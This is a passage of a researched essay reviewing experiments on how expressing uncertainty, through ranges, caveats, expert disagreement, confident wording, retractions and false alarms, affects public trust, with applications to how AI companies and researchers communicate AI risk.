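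The vague caveat may do worse because, without a range to show the limits of the uncertainty, people imagine more than there is. In the first experiment, they rated the figure's uncertainty at 4.14 out of 7 when it stood alone, 4.78 with a range and 5.82 with the caveat. The width of the range seems to matter less than one might expect. In the third experiment, the article gave a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and including the range did not significantly lower trust in the civil servants responsible for the figure. The top of that range is nearly 13 times the bottom, but estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe can differ a hundredfold or more, so the result may not apply to them.

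Single hedging words did not measurably reduce trust, but they also conveyed very little uncertainty. People who read "an estimated 116,000" did not think the number was any more uncertain than people who read "116,000" did. An AI company that only writes "we estimate" has probably not conveyed any uncertainty.

The fifth experiment is the most realistic. On 15 October 2019, visitors to the BBC News website saw one of three versions of a real article about the labour market, in which unemployment had risen to "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers who took a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain but trusted it, the statisticians and the journalist just as much. Apart from the range, the experiment tested only the word "estimated", not a vague caveat. Readers also already thought well of the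 statisticians, rating their trustworthiness 5.3 out of 7 on average, so the result is weak evidence about sources that people distrust.

Forecasts might be different, because people may forgive uncertainty about the future or take it as proof that nobody knows anything. In a second experiment, Kerr and colleagues gave 2,309 people in the UK a figure for average daily deaths from Covid-19, either for the past week or for the coming one. Trust in the source stayed the same whether the figure came alone, with a range or with a vague caveat, and whether it was an estimate or a forecast, though next week's deaths are much easier to forecast than what AI will do by 2100. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number.

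### When experts disagree

Much of the uncertainty about AI risk takes the form of expert disagreement, which researchers have long thought more damaging than giving a range. Gustafson and Rice (2020) reviewed 68 experiments from 48 publications, with almost 39,000 participants, in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. They counted an effect as negative if people became less inclined to believe a message, find it credible or follow its advice. Seventeen publications reported negative effects of disagreement, and none reported an overall positive effect. Ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

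*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) averaged effect sizes from 43 articles and found a different pattern. It analyzed credibility separately from attitudes, which included belief in the claim.

| Kind of uncertainty | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in knowledge | +0.09 | −0.05 (not significant) |
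| Expert disagreement | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Imprecise measurements, including ranges | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.15 |

The two reviews agree that disagreement makes people somewhat less favourable to a claim. This makes sense, because hearing that some experts reject a claim is evidence against it, whereas a range around a number isn't evidence against the number. The reviews differ on whether disagreement also reduces credibility. Gustafson and Rice counted lost belief and lost credibility together, so many of the negative results could reflect lost belief alone. They also counted significant results, which gives a tiny experiment as much weight as a large one. Guo and colleagues' average avoids that problem, but its margin of error runs from −0.19 to +0.02, so a small loss of credibility remains quite possible. Their average also combines the credibility of the message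 with that of its source.

The reviews differ about ranges too. The average of −0.15 for attitudes comes from only three studies. Guo and colleagues grouped statements such as "it could be somewhat higher or lower" with ranges, while Gustafson and Rice's category covered only uncertainty expressed in numbers. The vague caveat did much worse than ranges in the experiments on official statistics, so mixing the two could make ranges look more harmful than they are.

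It probably also matters whether the speaker reports a disagreement or takes part in one. In an experiment in *Conflictive Uncertainty*, participants rated the credibility of sources who gave information about a medicine. Sources who disagreed with each other scored an average of 38 out of 100, while sources who gave ambiguous information scored 49. When the sources were doctors, the scores were 51 and 62. Both differences are about half a standard deviation, far larger than any in Guo and colleagues' table. A 2019 review by van der Bles and colleagues describes a similar result. People found sources less credible when half of the experts linked aluminium to Alzheimer's disease and half denied a link than when all of them agreed that the matter was uncertain.

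A speaker who says that experts disagree may lose no more trust than one who admits to a lack of data. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) told some people that the evidence for a Covid-19 death rate was uncertain because experts disagreed, and others that it was uncertain because data were lacking. Both groups trusted the figure less than people who read it without a caveat, and the two groups did not differ significantly.

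The public often sees disagreement about AI as a quarrel, with one well-known scientist warning of extinction and another calling the warning nonsense. If the experiments on conflicting sources apply to AI, both scientists lose credibility. A joint statement of what they agree is unknown and how far apart their estimates are might damage their credibility less. This would be worth testing, because scientists who disagree can't honestly pretend to agree.

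### What the listener already believes

An average effect close to zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that admitting uncertainty would lower trust among people who agreed with a message and raise it among people who doubted it.

In one experiment, researchers first asked 601 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. Each participant then read that mRNA vaccines either were or were not linked to Bell's palsy, a form of facial paralysis. Some versions added that the finding was uncertain and explained why. A second experiment, with 1,001 Americans, used the same design to test the claim that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900.

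People who doubted a message trusted its source more when it admitted uncertainty, while people who already agreed with it trusted the source less. Trust therefore depended less on prior agreement when the message admitted uncertainty. In the hurricane experiment, each standard deviation increase in how well the message fitted a person's beliefs was associated with 0.46 standard deviations more trust in the source when the message admitted no uncertainty, but only 0.05 more when it did. In the vaccine experiment, the figures were 0.53 and 0.27.

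The hurricane experiment found this pattern whichever claim people read. The vaccine experiment found it clearly only for the message that there was no link, perhaps because too few people with strong opinions had read the other message. But the 2020 experiments on official statistics found no such pattern, even for immigration, which divides opinion in the UK. Dries and colleagues suggest that those messages weren't controversial enough. A figure for net migration doesn't contradict either side, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and it needs to be tested separately.

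Suppose an AI company announces that its new model gives novices no useful help in making weapons. If the pattern holds for AI, and the company adds "but our tests were small and could have missed something", it would gain trust among people who think AI is dangerous and lose some among people who think the danger is exaggerated. A campaigner who adds a caveat to a warning would gain trust among sceptics and lose some among supporters. Admitting uncertainty would then be most useful to speakers who want to reach people who disagree with them, and less welcome to those who depend on their own supporters for donations or votes.

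A caveat can still weaken belief in the claim. In the vaccine experiment, people who thought vaccines were safe were more likely to believe in a link to Bell's palsy if the message denying the link admitted some uncertainty. They moved away from their earlier view even though they trusted the uncertain message less. Dries and colleagues found no sign that admitting uncertainty widened the gap between the two sides in either trust or belief.

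People's views of science and scientists also affect how they respond. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment on climate research in which people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty than people who saw it as a search for absolute truths. In another experiment, telling people that more experts agreed about an environmental policy increased support among those who trusted scientists but decreased it among those who didn't, possibly because they saw near-unanimity as a sign of collusion.

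*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* discusses one possible remedy, which is to follow an admission of uncertainty by explaining that uncertainty is a normal part of research. It cites evidence that such an explanation can cancel the usual link between seeming tentative and seeming less credible. The cited research did not vary tentativeness experimentally, so it can't show that tentativeness caused the lower credibility.

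### Poor evidence and uncertainty without limits

Admitting that the evidence is poor lowers trust more than giving a range does. Schneider and colleagues ran three experiments about the Covid-19 death rate with 6,489 people in the UK. In the first, in April 2020, everyone read that an estimated 8 out of 100 people who tested positive would die. Those who also read that the quality of the evidence was uncertain thought the figure less trustworthy and were less willing to base decisions on it. The effect was small, and differences between the messages explained about 1.5% of the variation in trust.

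The later experiments compared several labels describing the quality of the evidence behind a figure. People who read that the evidence was high-quality did not trust the figure significantly more than people who read nothing about its quality. People who read that the evidence was low-quality trusted the figure less, and those who read that its quality was uncertain reacted similarly. *Navigating doubt* also reports that uncertainty about a new medical treatment made people think it less effective and less acceptable, whatever the reason for the uncertainty.

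Given these results, an AI company that cares only about being believed would keep quiet about the quality of its evidence. It would gain almost nothing by saying the evidence is excellent, and it would lose trust by admitting the evidence is poor. Listeners would then be unable to tell which companies have good evidence. This is a good argument for rules that make every speaker rate the evidence, as the UN's climate panel requires of its authors.

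However, Schneider and colleagues measured trust in the information, not in the people who provided it. A warning label on a weak figure is supposed to make people rely on that figure less. Readers may still have thought well of whoever added the label.

Climate researchers have also compared uncertainty that has clear limits with uncertainty that doesn't. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed a representative sample of Americans a prediction of sea level rise. Adding the best and worst cases increased trust in the scientists, but adding only the worst case did not. The gain disappeared when the researchers also told participants that nobody could quantify the full effects because storm surges are unpredictable.

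Uncertainty about AI is usually more like the storm surges. A company can give a range for how much a model helped novices in a trial, but it can't put a limit on what uses thousands of people will eventually find for it. An honest company would mention both, and might gain no trust from the range. A less scrupulous one could appear open and precise by giving the range and leaving out everything it can't measure.

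Admitting ignorance doesn't always lower trust. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment in which people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limitations. Earthquakes are rare and destructive, so they are a closer comparison for AI catastrophe than unemployment is. Guo and colleagues also found a small gain in credibility from admitting gaps in knowledge. They tentatively suggest that people attribute such gaps to the complexity of nature and give scientists credit for being open about them. An AI company may get less of that credit because it built the model itself, so saying "we don't fully understand what it can do" could sound like an admission of carelessness.

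### Does sounding sure win more trust?

Even if giving an honest range barely reduces trust, a speaker might be trusted more for sounding completely sure. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, found evidence of a "confidence heuristic", meaning that people take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Participants compared two imaginary financial advisers who judged how likely various shares were to rise. They tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, who gave more extreme probabilities, and to think that adviser knew more.

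*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events and then made their own predictions. As in earlier research, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not think less of advisers who gave a range or a numerical probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When they had to choose, participants were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain advice than one who gave certain advice.

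Gaertig and Simmons conclude that advisers benefit from speaking confidently but not from false certainty. An adviser who says "There is a 10% chance of this, and here is how we arrived at the figure" expresses uncertainty about the event but confidence in the judgement. "We're not sure, maybe 10%" gives the same probability but invites doubt about the adviser. This may also help explain why vague caveats do worse than ranges. An adviser who gives a range seems to have worked out how uncertain the estimate is, whereas one who says "it could be somewhat higher or lower" seems not to have done so.

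Admitting uncertainty can also make a source seem more honest but less competent. Recchia and colleagues cite a study in which 66% of participants thought a source more honest for discussing the uncertainty in its numbers. But van der Bles and colleagues quote an earlier conclusion that this sense of honesty "did not seem to offset concerns about the agency's competence". A study could therefore find no effect on overall trust because the two changes cancel out. The BBC experiment doesn't support that explanation, though, because readers rated the statisticians' competence separately, and the range made no difference to that rating either.

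Confidence has a clearer advantage when a message has to spread. Social media users share posts about scientific findings less often when the posts express more uncertainty. So even if a caveat doesn't lower readers' trust, it can reduce how many people read the message. If a cautious researcher and an overconfident one post about the same AI risk, the overconfident post will probably spread further and leave the public thinking that researchers are surer than they are. Experiments that show each participant one message can't detect this effect, because the message reaches participants without anyone having to share it.

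In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues acknowledge that sounding certain about Covid-19 vaccines could help at first, but could do damage later if the evidence didn't justify that certainty.

### Distrusting a chatbot is different from distrusting whoever warns about it

Research on warnings about AI has so far tended to measure people's trust in the AI. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 American adults on using chatbots for health advice. One group saw only the usual small disclaimer that AI can make mistakes. The others read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some cards described risks of AI in general, and others risks specific to health. Some participants also read about how chatbots work and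 why they go wrong. Everyone then looked at the same five sample conversations and rated their trust in AI assistants.

Average trust was 2.73 out of 5 among people who read the cards and 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. That is about twice the drop in trust that the vague caveat caused in the experiments on official statistics. Cards about health lowered trust more than cards about AI in general, while explaining how chatbots work made no significant difference.

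Zhou and colleagues asked whether chatbots were competent, honest and interested in the user's well-being. They did not ask about whoever wrote the warnings, so their result isn't evidence that warnings reduce trust in the speaker. A pharmacist who tells a customer that a popular painkiller can damage the stomach lowers the customer's trust in the painkiller, but very likely raises their trust in the pharmacist. Similarly, the cards were meant to reduce trust in chatbots, particularly among people who relied on them without understanding them. The cards also warned of known faults, which is different from admitting that one doesn't know how large a risk is.

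Although their trust was lower, people who read the cards were no more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot than those who saw only the disclaimer. They became less likely to prefer a chatbot to a web search for medical questions, but still preferred it for emotional companionship.

When a company warns about its own model, trust in the company is harder to separate from trust in the model. If a company says its chatbot invents medical facts, a user may trust the chatbot less, trust the company more for saying so, and trust the company less for releasing the chatbot anyway. A survey with only the question "How much do you trust this company's AI?" would combine all three reactions. To learn how admitting uncertainty affects an AI company's reputation, researchers would need to ask separately about the model, the particular claim and the company, and use a real company that people already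 have opinions about.

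## What happens to trust when a confident claim proves wrong?

When a claim proves wrong, a speaker who sounded certain loses more trust than one who admitted uncertainty, though admitting uncertainty prevents only part of the damage. The extra loss depends on listeners finding out that the claim was wrong, which could take decades for some claims about AI. The evidence comes from experiments on vaccines, natural hazards, share tips and car accidents.

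### Bad news about a vaccine

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux and colleagues asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine on the news. They ran the study in November 2020, when few people knew how well any vaccine worked. One group read that the representative could "confirm" that the vaccine was 60% effective, and that it would significantly reduce infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. The other group read that the vaccine was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data didn't allow a more precise estimate, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Both groups then read that, according to the most reliable research, the vaccine was closer to 40% effective.

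The two groups trusted the representative equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the bad news, but ended 0.34 standard deviations lower (margin of error 0.12 to 0.55) among people who had read the certain version. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the uncertain version would give the higher rating about 60% of the time. The published statistics imply that admitting uncertainty reduced the loss of trust by a little over a third, so most of the loss came from being wrong.

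The representative who gave a range was wrong too, because 40% lies outside 50% to 70%. This suggests that people gave some credit for admitting uncertainty. But the uncertain announcement gave a range, explained it and made weaker promises about infections and restrictions, and Batteux and colleagues can't say which of these differences mattered.

The participants also started with little trust in the government's handling of the pandemic, rating it 2.1 out of 5 on average. Batteux and colleagues speculate that people may take uncertainty as honesty from a politician but as incompetence from a doctor. If so, the result would apply better to an AI company that people suspect of self-interest than to a respected university laboratory.

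In the second experiment, the speaker had to reverse a claim completely. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, showed 800 people a statement from a fictitious health authority that a new Covid-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. One version of the statement admitted no uncertainty, and another admitted some without giving a reason. The other two explained the uncertainty, saying either that few people had received the vaccine so far or that the authority had incomplete information about what happened to patients. Participants rated the authority's trustworthiness before and after learning that new data did show a link. The authority lost less trust if it had admitted uncertainty, and explaining the uncertainty did not appear to harm trust.

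This vaccine experiment is the closest to a common kind of AI safety claim. A company that reports no sign of a dangerous ability in its new model may have to announce a few months later that users have found one. In an interview for Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), Dries warned against reading too much into the result because the experiment had "a very artificial setup". The participants were also mostly young and educated.

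### What a range protects

The largest of the three experiments measured belief in the claim instead of trust in the speaker. In December 2020, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns asked 2,165 people in the UK about a hypothetical vaccine (*Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*). Some read the manufacturer's estimate that it was 90% effective, and others read that 2 people in 10,000 would have serious side effects. Some people in each group also saw a range, 83% to 97% for effectiveness or 1 to 6 in 10,000 for side effects, and others saw the range with an explanation of why nobody could be more exact.

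Adding the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. Stedtnitz and colleagues found only one negative effect: people who read the explanation about side effects rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale, possibly because the explanation mentioned that side effects might appear later.

Participants then read an update, based on a few months of use, that lowered the effectiveness figure to 83% or raised the side-effect figure to 6 in 10,000, the worst values in the original ranges. People who had seen the range for effectiveness were now more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the 90%. The difference for side effects was in the same direction but not quite significant. Seeing a range did little to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was. Average willingness dropped by only 0.14 points, so there was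 little decline to prevent.

Stedtnitz and colleagues think a range helps by making bad news less surprising. They asked participants how the update compared with what they had expected:

| What people had seen at first | Effectiveness "about as expected" | Side effects "about as expected" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 11% | 36% |
| Estimate and range | 30% | 46% |
| Estimate, range and explanation | 32% | 48% |

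The range did reduce surprise, but 61% of the people who had seen the range for effectiveness still said the vaccine was less effective than they had expected. They had apparently taken the 90% as a promise and given the range little weight. An AI company that publishes "25%, with a range from 15% to 40%" should therefore expect many readers to feel misled if the answer turns out to be 40%.

The rate of side effects had tripled, from 2 to 6 in 10,000, yet more than a third of the people who had seen no range said it was about what they expected. Stedtnitz and colleagues suggest that the two rates may have seemed much the same. If people treat small probabilities of an AI catastrophe in the same way, a researcher who raised an estimate from 0.02% to 0.06% might lose little trust, but might also fail to convey that anything had changed.

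### Blame falls on the forecaster

A confident claim that proves wrong may reduce trust in the speaker more than it reduces willingness to follow the speaker's advice. Batteux and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on investment forecasts that proved incorrect. People found the forecasters less trustworthy if the forecasts had not acknowledged uncertainty, but they did not withdraw their money. The vaccine experiment gave a similar result. After the bad news, the gap between the two groups was 0.34 standard deviations for trust in the representative and 0.20 for willingness to be vaccinated, and the second gap was not statistically significant.

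If AI companies are like investment forecasters in this respect, a company that wrongly assured the public its model was safe could lose much of its credibility but keep most of its customers. The risk of losing customers would then do little to discourage overconfident safety claims.

### When the "unlikely" happens

In those experiments, the speaker's estimate was clearly wrong. A probability is harder to judge, because an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how people react when an unlikely event happens.

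In the first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres from an erupting volcano. The forecast described this as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or as both, in either order. Participants rated how knowledgeable the volcanologist seemed and how much they trusted the information. They then learned that the lava had gone further than 3.5 kilometres, and rated the volcanologist again.

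The volcanologist lost credibility in every version. Some loss is reasonable, since by Bayes' rule the event is evidence in favour of any rival who gave it a higher probability. But the loss was greatest after "unlikely" and smallest after "20% likelihood". In a second experiment, with 243 people and forecasts about a flood or a forest fire, "unlikely" again led to the greatest loss. A range of 10–30% led to about the same loss as 20%, and in a third experiment a narrower range of 15–25% made no significant difference either.

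Jenkins and colleagues expected ranges to do better than single numbers. In an earlier experiment on intelligence forecasts, people who learned that a terrorist attack had happened found the forecaster more credible and less to blame if the forecast had been a range. That advantage did not appear for floods and fires.

Their results also complicate the usual advice to print a number beside a probability word. Although the number helps readers understand the word, speakers who said "unlikely (20% likelihood)" lost significantly more credibility than those who said only "20% likelihood". The order seems to matter, since people judged "20% likelihood (unlikely)" to be less wrong than "unlikely" alone. Speakers who use both should probably put the number first.

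The wording had no clear effect on what people said they would do. After the event, they were willing to pay more for home insurance, by about the same amount whether they had first read a word or a number. The format therefore affected the expert's reputation more than it affected people's willingness to take precautions.

### Listeners judge the advice

Numbers might do better than words because people like them, or because "unlikely" sounds like a promise that nothing will happen. To find out which, Collins and Mandel also tested forecasts that came out right (*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, 2019). Participants imagined a financial adviser telling them how likely a company's shares were to rise substantially over the next year. They then learned that they had followed the forecast and whether the shares had gone up or down. The adviser's credibility was the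 average of participants' ratings of how accurate the forecast had been, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future.

The table shows the results of two experiments, with 258 and 601 people. Differences are in standard deviations.

| Chance of a rise, according to the adviser | What the shares did | More credible wording | Size of the difference |
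|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Rose | The number | 0.96 and 0.80 |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Fell | The word | 0.80 and 0.46 |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Rose | Neither | Not significant |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Fell | Neither | Not significant |

The first row matches the results for volcanoes and floods. In the second row, "unlikely" earned the adviser more credibility than "a 20% chance" when the shares fell, so people don't simply prefer numbers. Collins and Mandel conclude that "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, so it sounds like advice not to buy. "A 20% chance" is less clear advice, so the adviser gets less credit if the shares fall and less blame if they rise. "Likely" and "70%" both sound like advice to buy.

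When Collins and Mandel asked participants in the second experiment what number they took "unlikely" to mean, the average answer was 48%, which counts against the explanation that people understood it as almost impossible. Credibility depended heavily on whether the adviser had seemed to give clear advice and whether that advice had worked out. After taking this into account, Collins and Mandel found that the forecast's numerical accuracy had almost no relationship with credibility, so listeners were not judging probabilities the way the Brier score does.

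Collins and Mandel recommend separating forecasts from advice. If an AI company states the chance of misuse separately from its reasons for adding safeguards, a year without misuse won't make the safeguards look unjustified.

The results suggest an uncomfortable incentive to describe risks in words instead of numbers. Suppose a company privately thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals will use its model in a major attack. On the figures from the second experiment, calling the attack "unlikely" would earn the company 0.46 standard deviations more credibility than saying "20%" if no attack came, and 0.80 less if one did. Given a 20% chance of an attack, "unlikely" has an average advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations, and it would keep some advantage until the chance reached about 37%. This calculation assumes that people would judge a forecast about an attack as they judged a share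 tip, and a company would presumably care much more about its reputation after an attack. Still, the incentive may help explain why institutions often use the word "unlikely".

The same pattern could put people who warn about small risks at a disadvantage. One researcher might say there is "a 10% chance" of an AI catastrophe by 2030 while another, meaning the same thing, says a catastrophe is "unlikely". If no catastrophe happens, the second researcher will probably look wiser. Numbers do not seem to help people who say that something is likely, either. Jenkins and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of theirs in which wording made no difference when a "likely" event failed to happen.

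### Confidence pays until somebody checks

Before they know whether a claim is right, listeners tend to take confidence as a sign of knowledge, but a single mistake can reverse this. In an experiment that the British Psychological Society describes, people at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

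In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) found that an error does more harm to a witness's overall credibility if the witness was confident about the erroneous statement. They think people treat the error as evidence of how well the witness's confidence matches the facts in general. One mistake is very weak evidence of that, but in their experiment it changed which witness people believed, even though it had nothing to do with the accident at issue. If the same holds for AI companies, an executive who is confidently wrong about when a product will be ready may lose credibility on safety as well.

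Later work suggests that listeners consider more than whether a speaker was wrong. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney ran two more experiments in which people chose between opposing witnesses, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain the choices. People believed witnesses who had shown that they knew when to be sure, and considered whether a witness had good reason to believe a mistaken claim. This should help calibrated speakers, who will be wrong quite often. If an event they gave a 70% chance doesn't happen, they can explain what the estimate was based on.

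People treat advisers much as they treat witnesses. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that accurate advisers benefited from showing confidence, while confident advisers who proved inaccurate received low credibility ratings. But they also found that people went back to relying on confidence when information about how the advice had turned out was unavailable or costly to get.

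Claims about AI vary widely in how soon anyone can check them. A company that predicts what its model will be able to do in six months risks embarrassment when that time is up. Someone who says AI will certainly cause human extinction by 2100, or certainly won't, can benefit from sounding sure for the rest of their career. The experiments on witnesses and advisers therefore give little reason to expect that concern for reputation will deter people from making the most extreme claims.

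Even when a result is public, checking it takes time that most people won't spend. Websites that grade famous predictions make checking faster, but when they leave out a cautious speaker's hedges, that speaker loses the advantage that the witnesses with well-judged confidence had.

### Admitting the mistake

When a claim proves wrong, the speaker has to decide whether to admit it. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2023 study of media retractions by Freitag and co-authors, who found that retractions made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced trust. An organisation that cared only about its reputation might therefore be tempted to keep quiet.

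But keeping quiet works only if nobody else exposes the mistake. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which conflicting messages about whether red meat causes cancer reduced trust in scientists. Trust fell more when researchers or their findings disagreed than when one source changed its own guidance. This suggests an AI company would do better to correct a safety claim itself than to wait for an outside researcher to contradict it. The experiment measured trust in scientists generally, though, and people may be less forgiving of a company with something to sell.

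Apologising seems to help less than expected. *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology* compared people's reactions after an apology or a denial. The researchers expected later positive information to restore trust more after an apology. Among the 204 participants, trust ratings improved after both, but the improvement was 0.27 standard deviations greater after a denial, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

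Participants' willingness to take a risk did not recover after either response. If trust means a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, as Mayer and colleagues define it, this result matters more than the improved ratings. After an AI company apologizes, people might tell a pollster that they think better of the company but still be no more willing to rely on its next safety claim.

Denial is still not a sensible policy for a company that was wrong, because later evidence can expose a false denial as a second and worse failing. The effect of an apology probably also depends on what the company admits. If it says "We underestimated how quickly the model would learn to do this", it admits a lapse in competence, and the admission may count in favour of its integrity. A company that says "We had a worrying test result and didn't publish it" is admitting a lack of integrity, which gives people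 a reason to doubt the apology as well.

### Preparing people for a change of mind

It may be easier to prepare listeners for a correction than to repair trust afterwards. Gretton and colleagues tested this in 2021 with changes in official Covid-19 advice, such as whether to wear masks. Reminding people of the changes lowered experts' credibility, but less so if people had first read that such changes are expected and a sign of scientific progress. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, which Gretton co-wrote, describes such advance warning as promising, though the experiment used invented social media users to draw attention to the changes.

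The timing may matter. Another team of researchers waited until after advice about antibiotics had changed to explain that such changes are normal. The explanation had no effect on the credibility of doctors or medical experts, but the change hadn't lowered their credibility in the first place. In a third experiment, a health ministry announced uncertain information about a flu outbreak and explained in the same message that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks. People still trusted the ministry less than when it had sounded certain.

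When it releases a model, an AI company could prepare people for corrections by saying, "We will repeat these tests every three months, and we expect at least one result to change." This is better than a general warning that AI is unpredictable, which the company could use to excuse any mistake. Outsiders would also know when to look for a correction, so they will notice if none appears.

### From an experiment to a real AI company

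In these experiments, people read the claim and the bad news in one sitting, even when the story said that a week or several months had passed. Batteux and colleagues point out that over a real interval, people may forget the first claim and not notice that the new information contradicts it. Forgetting would help a speaker who had been too sure, but it could hurt one who had admitted uncertainty early, because that admission can protect the speaker only if listeners remember it or somebody reminds them.

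The experimenters also told participants the truth, and participants had no reason to dispute it. Real AI claims are seldom so clearly proved wrong, and both Amodei and Hinton have defended predictions that others count as misses. Listeners who already like a speaker can accept such a defence and lose no trust, while critics count the claim as another failure.

People also already have opinions of a real company when they hear its claims. The health authority and the vaccine manufacturer were fictional, and the government representative was unnamed. Someone who has used a company's chatbot every day for two years may overlook one mistaken safety claim, while someone who expects the company to lie may take the mistake as proof that it does.

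All three vaccine experiments tested claims that proved too reassuring, whereas many disputed claims about AI are warnings. When a warning proves wrong, people learn that they are safer than they thought. They may feel relieved, or annoyed at having taken needless precautions, but they haven't suffered the harm that follows false reassurance. The next section covers whether trust declines after several false warnings, which researchers have studied mainly with weather and other hazards.

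Using admissions of uncertainty to protect trust also carries a risk. Dries told Undark that scientists should aim to be trustworthy, not simply to keep people's trust. In the experiments, an admission of uncertainty protected a speaker whose range had missed the truth, and a wide range protected forecasters about as well as a narrow one. A careless company could get the same protection by attaching "our understanding may change" to every safety claim, without doing any more testing. To tell its caveats from those of a careful company, listeners would need to know what each company had tested and how often its earlier claims had held up.

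## Do repeated warnings without a disaster wear trust out?

Repeated warnings without a disaster can wear trust out, but they don't always. Some studies of tornado warnings link false alarms to more deaths or lower trust, while others find that people keep taking shelter. In laboratory games, false alarms make people less likely to follow the next warning, though stating a probability with each warning weakens this effect. These results are an imperfect guide to warnings about AI, because tornadoes return every year and an AI catastrophe might happen only once.

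### When an improbable disaster justifies a warning

A false alarm isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that preparing for a disaster costs 1 and being caught unprepared costs 20. Anyone who prepares pays 1 whatever happens. Anyone who doesn't pays, on average, 20 times the probability of the disaster. Preparing is therefore worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1/20, or 5%. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule:

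prepare if probability > cost of preparing ÷ loss if unprepared

If a speaker gives ten separate warnings, each of a disaster with a 10% chance, heeding them all costs 10, while ignoring them all costs 20 on average, so every warning is worth heeding. But a listener who only counted hits would think the speaker very unreliable, because on average nine of the ten disasters won't happen, and there is a 35% chance that none will.

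Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to the fable. They suppose that answering a cry takes six villagers an hour, at $10 each, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. Responding would cost $60 and could save $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if up to 90% of his shouts are false alarms. Aesop's villagers stopped responding after two or three false alarms, but his boy was lying, so the fable is a poor guide to honest warnings. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the boy gives an honest probability, and the villagers still call him an alarmist when no wolf appears.

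The rule assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold in the first example rises from 5% to 10%. This matters for AI because nobody knows how well most proposed precautions would work.

### Speakers and listeners with different costs

People who weigh the harms differently will want warnings at different probabilities. Suppose a campaigner thinks an AI-enabled attack on hospitals would do 100 times as much harm as a proposed safety law. The owner of a small software firm, who would bear much of the law's cost, thinks the attack would do only five times as much. The campaigner would then want a warning once the chance of an attack passed 1%, and the owner once it passed 20%. If both put the chance at 10%, the campaigner has good reason to warn and the owner has good reason to object. Anyone listening would probably think they disagreed about the chance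 of an attack, even though their estimates were the same.

If the campaigner warns of every danger with a probability above 1% but never gives the probability, most of the warnings will be about dangers below the owner's threshold. The owner may then do best to ignore them all, including the occasional one at 40%. Roulston and Smith argue that a forecaster who gives only a warning has to guess the listeners' costs and how many false alarms they will tolerate. A forecaster who gives a probability can leave the decision to them. This works better when people can decide individually, as with carrying an umbrella, than when a government has to choose one threshold for everybody. The owner's estimate may also leave out what the patients stand to lose.

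The campaigner could also warn less often. Roulston and Smith model listeners who become less likely to comply as the speaker lowers the probability threshold for issuing a warning. In the simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common, preparing costs almost nothing, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold. The best threshold is then about 58%, close to the 60% that the UK's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But that result depends on high-probability forecasts being common. When they are rare and listeners are very impatient, raising the threshold reduces expected losses by less than 5%. AI catastrophe looks more like the second case, since a researcher who waited to be 60% sure might never warn anyone, or might warn them too late to help.

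### Tornado warnings and what people do about them

According to Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so researchers have had many chances to look for a cry-wolf effect.

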